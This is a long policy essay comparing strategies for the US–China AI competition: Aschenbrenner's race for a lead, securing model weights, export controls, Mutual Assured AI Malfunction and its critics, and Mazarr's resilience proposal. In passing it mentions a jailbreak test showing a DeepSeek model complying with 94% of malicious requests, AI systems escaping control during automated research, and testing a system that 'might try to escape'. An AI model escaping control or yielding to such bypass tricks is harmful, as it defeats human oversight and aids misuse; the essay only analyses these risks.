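Aschenbrenner's other reason for wanting America to win is that a dictator with advanced AI might never lose power. Past dictators needed soldiers and policemen, who could rebel, but this one could rely on obedient robots and near-perfect lie detectors. He says he does not know which values are right, so he wants the technology to be controlled by societies that can correct their mistakes.

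The lead is meant to give the leading country time. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or moving much of its computing power from improving AI to controlling it. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. He expects a country with such a small lead to keep racing without pausing.

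Aschenbrenner puts negotiation last because he thinks a treaty between equals would collapse. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they renounced nuclear weapons, and backed the bargain with its military power. Amodei puts more weight on rewards. As *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out, his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that democracies should share the benefits of AI with a widening group of countries in return for their support.

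In May 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, published an updated argument in *2028*. It calls for a US lead of 12 to 24 months over China and describes a continuing contest instead of a race with a finish line. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. The company would profit if its Chinese competitors fell behind, which is a reason to treat its account with some caution, but it cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models,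 but they don't show that an American lead would make Chinese developers more careful.

### Guarding weights, ideas and chips

A lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. A thief who copies the file containing a model's weights gets the finished system without paying for the research. Aschenbrenner's worst fear is that China will steal an AI system that can do AI research, just as the United States is about to use it to build superintelligence. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, however far behind it had been.

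To prevent this, he wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Vetted staff would work in secure rooms, nobody could run code without approval from several people, and the National Security Agency would regularly try to break in. Data centres that serve customers would need the same protection as those that train models, because both hold the model weights. He doubts companies could do all this without the government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work and interviews with over 100 specialists, agrees that securing a national project "wouldn't be easy".

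RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. In a talk called *Security*, one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, said it aims to give American laboratories the option of reaching that level within three years.

Limits on publication protect the methods that developers use to build a model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the best American methods could soon be equivalent to a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and that only a few dozen people at a laboratory needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. The leading laboratories had already stopped publishing most of their advances, but he thought their security was so poor that rivals would learn about them anyway. He thought trading firms did better, since they keep secrets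 that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

Companies complain that tight security would slow them down. Aschenbrenner replies that this is a problem of incentives. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to a competitor that doesn't, but the country is better off if every company accepts it, because progress at 90% speed that stays secret is better than full-speed progress that is all stolen. This comparison is a little too simple because it assumes that everything is stolen under poor security and nothing under good security, when the real choice is between different amounts of leakage.

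Export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips are physical objects, so a government can try to stop them at the border, which it cannot do with ideas. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects this gap to reinforce itself, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and use the resulting models to speed up its research.

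Some critics think the controls push China to develop its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began before the controls. This is true, but the controls may still have made China try harder. Aschenbrenner was less confident about chips. In 2024 he thought China's existing technology might be good enough, since Huawei's chip was only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's equivalent. He also noted that China had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. He therefore gave secrets priority over chips, the reverse of Anthropic's order two years later.

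Anthropic also complains about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Stronger security for the weights would not stop this, because the developer needs only ordinary customer access to the better model. A company can make distillation harder, but it cannot hide what its best models do while it sells them to the public.

### American policy in late 2026

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission adopted part of this position in 2024, when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote its call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream.

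American policy since then has favoured speed much more than secrecy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden-era rule on the export of AI chips two days before it was due to take effect, saying that it would have "stifled American innovation". The government later let Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but it is powerful enough that Chinese developers want it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also endorsed open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights instead of keeping them secret.

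In September 2026 President Trump played down calls for an AI slowdown and declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Associated Press reported later that month, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), that he had promised not to hold the industry back. Rendall and colleagues see the chip sales to China as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument would judge the sales more harshly, because they supply China with the equipment it finds hardest to make for itself.

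### The case against arms control with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the case for going faster and selling China much less. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, in July 2026. They give two reasons why Beijing would favour an agreement on AI:

- China intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, but the Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not.
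- China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware that runs them, so it would gain by slowing the United States down while it tried to speed up.

An agreement that both sides kept might leave China in second place, so being behind gives China a good reason to want a treaty only if it expects to cheat or if the treaty would bind the United States more tightly. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that China would cheat.

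Dodge and Hochberg support this with historical examples. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and they say that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control agreements. They add that treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons covered, while a cheating rival went on learning. But by their own account, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty and lacked the will to stop it, so better inspection would not have helped. Versailles supports Baruch's worry about punishment more than it supports the claim that nobody can detect cheating.

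Dodge and Hochberg argue that an inspector could not tell harmful uses of AI from harmless ones by looking at the equipment, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They also argue that computing time and engineering talent are harder to cap than missiles. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check its facts elsewhere.

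Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled people instead of pursuing a treaty. They cite estimates that such controls would remain effective for five to ten years, but admit that the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg see these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but their plan also needs governments to track the same chips. If tracking can improve enough to make export controls work, it could also help verify a limit on computing power.

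They treat China's aims as settled, which puts them firmly in the deterrence model. If China is frightened instead, denying it technology and refusing every agreement would tend to confirm its fears. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that the story of national danger in *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Aschenbrenner partly answers this by writing that he does not know what the Chinese government intends, and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. He rests his case on how much democracies would lose if it didn't. That is a good reason to prepare for a hostile China, but the preparations can still help make China hostile.

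### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps also argues for moving quickly, but because she fears miscalculation. In her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, she compares the ambiguous period before AGI arrives to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants this period to be shorter, which would leave less time for such mistakes.

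She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate crises. They could estimate, for example, how a rival would respond to a blockade or what sanctions would do to their own economies. If rivals ran similar simulations and got similar results, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps's argument gives little support to secrecy. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the details of each system remain private, and she objects to treating AGI as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. She admits that this openness may be hard to achieve. A state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own could put itself at a disadvantage, and China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage.

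Speed also reduces the total risk of war only if it doesn't raise the risk in each month too much. Halving the length of the ambiguous period halves the total risk if the monthly risk stays the same, but increases it if the monthly risk more than doubles. Miles Brundage, who wrote the next chapter in the collection, thinks speed makes each month more dangerous, because developers cut corners and leaders have less time to understand what is happening. He also expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is closer to being right, there is much less of the ambiguous period left to shorten.

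### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on whoever holds the lead being able and willing to give up part of it. American companies now hold it, and they compete with each other as well as with China. A company a year ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of the next American one. Brundage wrote in 2025 that companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, although two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He also noted that, under the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each company might relax its safeguards if others did. Anthropic argues that close competition with Chinese laboratories would push companies to release models too soon. Close competition between American companies has the same effect, and export controls don't reduce it.

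Aschenbrenner can reply that the government would be in charge by then, since he thinks only a government project could protect the weights. A single project could pause without losing to a domestic competitor. But the decision would then be the president's, and Trump's statements in 2026 give little reason to expect him to pause.

Another possible reply is that safety measures slow a country down too little to require a large lead. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is so small that it is hard to tell whether they would help or hurt. If that is right, the United States can adopt them with the lead it has now, and safety is no longer much of a reason to seek a two-year lead. But Aschenbrenner has in mind a long pause when AI is improving fastest, which would use up much more of the lead, so the size of the lead would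 matter a great deal.

The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones but calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain". It adds that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private, which will make comparison harder. A government that thinks its lead could be anything from two months to two years will find it hard to pause for six months, and may well assume the lead is two months and keep racing. Guarding American secrets doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and if China responds by guarding its own, the estimate will become less accurate.

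### Finishing without a war

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China not launching a preventive attack, the threat MAIM relies on. His best reply is that the Chinese government did not yet take AGI seriously in 2024, and that strong physical security would make an attack harder. But he also expects China to "wake up" as AI improves, so its leaders would probably understand the stakes just as the American project neared success. A six-month pause for safety would give them another six months to act.

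Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to dictate terms, which China has the most reason to fear. A more limited ambition, such as Anthropic's continuing contest, would be less frightening, but it would also give the United States less power to impose safety rules on the rest of the world.

### Checking a secret project

Secrecy can make AI safer in some ways. Terrorists who steal a model can remove its safeguards, so keeping the weights secure also protects the public. Aschenbrenner adds that a data centre cut off from outside networks is a sensible place to test a system that might try to escape.

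But strict secrecy would also keep out many people who might notice a problem. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, staff would know only their own part of the work, and the government could threaten them with prison for leaking. An engineer who believed a system was dangerous might have nobody to tell except the managers who wanted to finish it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to stop attacks by a state would greatly slow safety research as well as capabilities research. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy a race encourages makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

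Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that companies should not be left to evaluate themselves. They propose keeping some outside scrutiny through government evaluators who can work inside the companies, handle classified information and protect trade secrets. In 2024 President Biden gave this role to the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These evaluators could run tests that no outside academic could, such as checking whether a model helps with weapons whose details are secret.

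Classified evaluation works well enough when the government is checking a private company. It is less reassuring when the government runs the project and wants to win, because the evaluators then report to the people they are supposed to check and depend on them for their jobs. Rendall and colleagues report that when the Trump administration moved to dismiss all recently hired federal employees in early 2025, most of the government's AI staff were among them. Zelikow and colleagues want allied countries to share the work of evaluation, which would give some evaluators a different employer. The United States would then have to let foreign officials examine its most closely guarded systems, and each additional person with access would increase the risk of a leak.

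## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the United States finish. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival do so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project if it sees the rival bidding for dominance, and they think the prospect of sabotage can stop both sides from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

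### From spying to missile strikes

A rival's superintelligence project threatens a state whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state attempting an intelligence recursion at full speed would probably lose control, even with the best safeguards available in 2025.

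A state would escalate its response in steps, beginning by spying on its rival's developers. It might then steal model weights or secretly interfere with training so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then attack them physically, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

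They also claim that AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. States therefore don't need a treaty, as long as they understand their situation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare to disrupt it, because that is already their job.

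Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both later built large arsenals. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, is a better precedent, although Iran had no nuclear weapons. These cases show that leaders consider preventive attacks on dangerous projects, but they are weaker evidence that leaders will attack a nuclear power.

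MAIM is both a prediction that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance and a recommendation that they accept this and keep their own projects vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM's authors blur the two. Someone could believe the prediction and still want the United States to protect its data centres, or think sabotage unlikely but wish that states would threaten it.

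### A threat that needs openness

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not think the standoff would stay stable without help. They want states to:

- explain in advance how they would escalate, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war;
- let rivals inspect data centres, so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers;
- build large data centres far from cities;
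- agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences;
- improve their cyberattacks, so that they have less need of missiles;
- keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, which may be harder to deter.

Inspection is a form of openness, and a state that explains its plans for escalation must be candid about its intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare inspection to the Open Skies Treaty, which let unarmed aircraft fly over other members' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. They also suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a data centre without revealing its secrets, and that rivals could share an off-switch.

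The threat of sabotage could help make a treaty work. Baruch wanted punishment that no great power could veto, and a state that can disable its rival's project does not need the Security Council's permission. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept inspection more readily if refusing it might lead to sabotage. They hope deterrence will hold for some years, until the two sides can move to an arrangement they can verify.

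MAIM conflicts much more directly with Aschenbrenner's plan for secrecy. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want American laboratories to reach SL5, the security level that would keep out the most capable states. Weaker security would give China a better view of American projects and let it sabotage them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to stop terrorists from stealing model weights. A laboratory would therefore need security that could stop a terrorist group but not the Chinese intelligence services. That balance would be hard to keep, particularly if AI makes small groups better at hacking.

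### Seeing the project

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests MAIM against a list of conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be able to see its rival's project and recognise when that project has become too dangerous. Its means of sabotage must work, and the rival must believe that the state will use them. The rival must also do better by holding back than by racing.

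Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can see each other's projects well enough for deterrence to work. His article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He argues that American spies might notice China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. This false positive could lead the United States to attack a harmless project. The spies might also miss a powerful new model design, a false negative that could let China gain a decisive advantage.

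Governments can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to detect. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 shows that spies can misjudge a rival's progress, but it is only modest evidence against MAIM because it roughly caught up with the best American models without surpassing them. A bid for dominance might need far more equipment and be easier to notice.

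Arnold also expects the United States to be easier to spy on than China. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, often with poor security, while China's are harder to infiltrate. Either government might spread false information to make its progress look slower, and neither could easily tell whether a foreign spy wanted to measure its progress or steal its work. If a state thinks its rival is about to attack, it has a reason to attack first. The rival can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to attack even sooner.

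Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the danger through inspection and better communication. This is a good answer if states would attack each other's projects anyway. If they wouldn't, a policy of sabotage would make mistakes about a rival's progress more dangerous, because officials would have to use the same unreliable information to decide whether to attack.

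### Recognising the line

Even with better intelligence, a state would still have to decide when to act. Abecassis thinks that fully automated AI research is a poor trigger because it may come too late. Once a rival has systems that can do the research, it might need very little time to turn them into a decisive advantage. The attacker would have to notice the change, decide what to do and succeed in that time.

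The rival could also approach the line gradually, with AI systems doing a little more of the research each month, so that no single month's change would seem to justify an attack. Deterrence theorists call this salami slicing. Abecassis adds that an AI system that is good at ordinary programming will probably be useful for AI research too, so a rival could come close to the line without meaning to. Even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after its main training. A foreign government judging it from outside would find it harder still.

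Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks failed to make the limits clear, a minor act of sabotage could warn the rival to stop.

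The power grid is not a close comparison, because everyone would know if it failed, and the uncertainty is mainly about how the United States would respond. With automated research, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened. Delaney's example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory is better. Nobody knows exactly what would make a NATO member shoot one down, but he thinks Russia would be bolder if it were sure that no member would. Vague limits can therefore discourage gradual advances, as long as both sides can see roughly how far an advance has gone.

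Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see, and an attacker would have more time to act. But this line would stop all advanced AI development, along with many of its benefits, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to stop only the most dangerous projects.

Inspectors could make a later line workable, but Abecassis finds the argument for how to get them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the state may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks the state would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets unrelated to AI. The argument is not completely circular, because ordinary spying might reveal enough to support an initial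 threat. But the threat would be weakest at the start, when the state most needed it to win access for inspectors.

### How much sabotage can achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think AI projects are easy to sabotage. Developing advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide or bury. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against all this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on AI.

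Abecassis thinks such attacks would delay a project but not stop it. Developers monitor training closely and save copies, so they could discard damaged work and restart from an earlier version. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, he has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other, but has not yet seen sabotage stop development. This is weak evidence because players do not face the consequences that real governments would, but it fits his point that developers could restart from an earlier version.

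Larger attacks also have limits. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections, as Mazarr later summarised it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres, move its work elsewhere or spread training across many sites.

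A delay might still be enough to prevent dominance. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If that estimate was right, an attack that delayed American developers by six months without affecting Chinese ones would have removed the lead. But if the United States sabotaged China in return, both would lose time and the gap might not change. China would also have to keep attacking, because American developers would recover.

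Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. It could force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research, and steer it away from the riskiest methods. They also say that a rival that insisted on fortifying its project would reveal its hostile intentions. This is doubtful, because a frightened state would fortify its data centres too. In Jervis's terms, fortification fits either the spiral model or the deterrence model, but Hendrycks and Khoja would be treating it as proof of the deterrence model.

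### Whether a rival would believe the threat

A state that could sabotage its rival might still be afraid to try. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might well choose to wait and risk American domination later rather than risk nuclear war immediately.

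Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Governments also treat AI training as a normal business activity and missile strikes on another country's companies as acts of war. The United States might therefore think a Chinese threat to strike was a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences.

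Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change when the danger changes, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive and that sabotage is a proportionate form of self-defence. In their view, a state can also show it is serious by escalating from small attacks to larger ones.

Threats of small attacks are credible because states already spy on and hack each other, but these attacks are the least likely to stop a project. Large attacks would do more damage, but the fear of war makes a government less likely to order them. Abecassis describes a similar problem in terms of denial and punishment. MAIM begins as deterrence by denial because it threatens to make the project fail, and strategists often consider this kind of deterrence more stable. If sabotage only delays the project, the state making the threat may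 have to threaten wider harm. This is deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

The target can also issue threats. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect its data centres and make its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a form of MAIM in which nobody has agreed on red lines. It would also preserve the possibility of an American victory, which accepting MAIM would give up. A president who slowed down because of Chinese threats could look weak at home, although Delaney thinks the government could say it was acting on its own safety concerns.

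### What a state gains by holding back

A threat deters only if the target is better off complying. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and his co-authors, who object that a state's loss from halting AI development would be "essentially the same" as its loss from a successful attack, because it would lose the programme either way. A state that expects to lose its programme whatever it does might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

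Let *V* be the value of completing the project, *C* the loss if sabotage stops it, *R* the value of holding back, and *p* the chance that sabotage succeeds. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC* on average. The threat deters only if this is less than *R*, which means *p* must be greater than (*V* − *R*)/(*V* + *C*).

If the RAND objection is right and holding back leaves a state as badly off as being sabotaged, then *R* equals −*C* and *p* would have to be greater than 1, so even certain sabotage would give the state no reason to hold back. Deterrence becomes possible if a state that holds back can keep its ordinary AI industry. If, for illustration, *V* is 10, *C* is 3 and *R* is 2, sabotage would need a 62% chance of success to deter the state. If superintelligence were worth ten times as much, making *V* 100, sabotage would need a 95% chance.

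Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that states would not have to give up AI. The threat would apply only to especially risky activities, such as an intelligence recursion, and not to ordinary AI. This would give states a reason to hold back, but only if the attacker can distinguish risky work from ordinary work and the target trusts the attacker to stop once the risky work ends. Delaney adds that China might limit its own AI development in return. If China sabotaged American projects while speeding ahead with its own, the United States would have little reason to comply and more reason to escalate.

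The high value of superintelligence is a harder problem for deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that a rival's superintelligence could end a state's independence, so they expect the state to take great risks to prevent it. But the same belief gives the leading state a strong reason to keep going despite the threat of sabotage. Abecassis suspects that the threat of a mere delay would not deter a state that thought its survival was at stake, though he allows that leaders who dislike risk might hold back if they thought sabotage was very likely to ruin a huge investment.

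The threat of sabotage could even make a state hurry. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues point out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack. An article from the Lowy Institute describes a similar pressure to launch an unfinished and unsafe system so that the rival cannot launch first. Under MAIM, a government that thought it was nearly done might cut its safety tests short to finish before the sabotage began.

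### When leaders might attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state into a preventive war, and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

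The case for MAIM focuses mainly on the danger from the country that is behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country ahead may be more dangerous, because it could use force to stop others from catching up. Their conclusion rests on judgements about how leaders would weigh various pressures, since no state has faced a rival with AGI.

The danger also depends on what leaders believe. A passage from the RAND version, quoted in the newsletter *Import AI*, puts the odds of a preventive attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Those are largely the beliefs that *Superintelligence Strategy* encourages. *Import AI* describes a dilemma in which telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping them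 ignorant would also be dangerous. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype surrounding AI and deterrence.

Mazarr does not think either government holds these beliefs yet. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition. Hendrycks and Khoja think many American security analysts already understand the argument for MAIM, and they assume Chinese analysts do too. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, leaders decide whether to go to war, and they may not agree with the analysts.

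Delaney quantifies the whole argument. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is considering sabotage.

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | about 60% |
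| All three happen | about 25% |

These are one researcher's guesses, and he gives reasons for and against each. They do not contradict Burdette and Demelash, because sabotage could delay a project for six months without causing a war. But a 25% chance is far too low to call MAIM the default. Delaney also notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, when the risk of further escalation would be greatest.

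### The nuclear comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a parallel to mutual assured destruction that would exist alongside nuclear deterrence rather than replace it. Both depend on each side remaining vulnerable, but they differ in what is vulnerable and when a state has to act.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards dominance |
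| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What each side must be able to detect | Missile launches | Research inside laboratories and data centres |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's society | Each side's AI projects |
| What must survive an attack | Enough weapons to retaliate | Nothing in particular |
| What happens if a state waits | It can still retaliate | It may lose its chance to act |

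Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, including visible attacks, known attackers and reliable retaliation. They conclude that MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM relies on preemption, in which a state acts before its rival's project can threaten it. They argue that a state can disable a dangerous project without retaliating or identifying an attacker, and that the fear of sabotage can deter a developer even if it never learns who was responsible.

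Advocates of deterrence by sabotage are right about retaliation but only partly right about identifying the attacker. They also want early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a warning works only if the rival knows who sent it and why. If a training run fails mysteriously, the developer may blame a software fault, its own staff or the wrong country. A state that wants to send a clear message may therefore have to admit what it did, which makes retaliation more likely.

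Mazarr raises a more basic objection, that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. In his view, the nuclear peace rested on the secure second strike, which left neither side much to gain from attacking first. It also made it safer for a president to wait after an uncertain warning of a Soviet attack, because some American missiles would survive even if the warning was true. Hendrycks and Schmidt similarly write in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that fear of retaliation discouraged each side from striking first during the Cold War.

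Under MAIM, a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project must attack before the project is complete, because the project is both the source of the threat and the target. If the state waits for better information, its rival may finish and become impossible to stop. Cold War strategists worried about weapons that were powerful but easy to destroy, because they tempted the other side to strike first. MAIM would deliberately keep the most important AI projects in that condition. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

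Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM should not have to meet the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, which succeeded even when those assumptions came under strain. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also give it the more modest goal of preventing the most dangerous AI development for some years while states build something more stable. They think the pressure to strike first comes from superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would direct that pressure into small, predictable steps.

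Here the defenders accept that MAIM depends on acting first and claim that states would want to do so anyway, which does not answer Mazarr's objection. Iran is also a poor comparison, because the United States was much stronger and did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so an attack that went wrong would be far more dangerous. The defenders' better argument is that clear warnings and inspections could slow a crisis, but those would have to be in place before either side felt threatened.

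The comparison also depends on whether superintelligence can defeat nuclear weapons. Fearon, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, thinks that well-prepared nuclear forces would survive. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI would still have its second strike, and so much less reason to sabotage its rival. The prediction made by Hendrycks and his co-authors holds only if superintelligence threatens that second strike, or if the main fear is loss of control, against which nuclear weapons offer no protection.

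Mazarr wants the United States to promise not to attack China's AI projects, and to protect its own by hiding, dispersing and fortifying them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, because they think a project that nobody can sabotage would frighten its rivals into more drastic action.

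## The case for resilience

In a 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr tentatively proposed an alternative to MAIM that he calls the Resilient Equilibrium. It depends on his forecast that superintelligence will come through many small steps, with AI far ahead of people in some fields while it still struggles in others. Many of AI's advantages would take years to matter, because people would have to test its discoveries and factories would have to make the products. If he is right, neither state will face a moment when it must attack or be overpowered.

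He is more worried about a series of serious but separate shocks. A terrorist might use AI to design a lethal pathogen, hackers might shut down a power grid, or a model might do damage that nobody intended. He thinks few of these shocks would come from a rival government, so attacking its data centres would not prevent them. His plan has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would coordinate on dangers they both fear, such as biological terrorism.
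- The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and get better at spotting accidents and tracing attacks.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry, its infrastructure and its society much harder to cripple.

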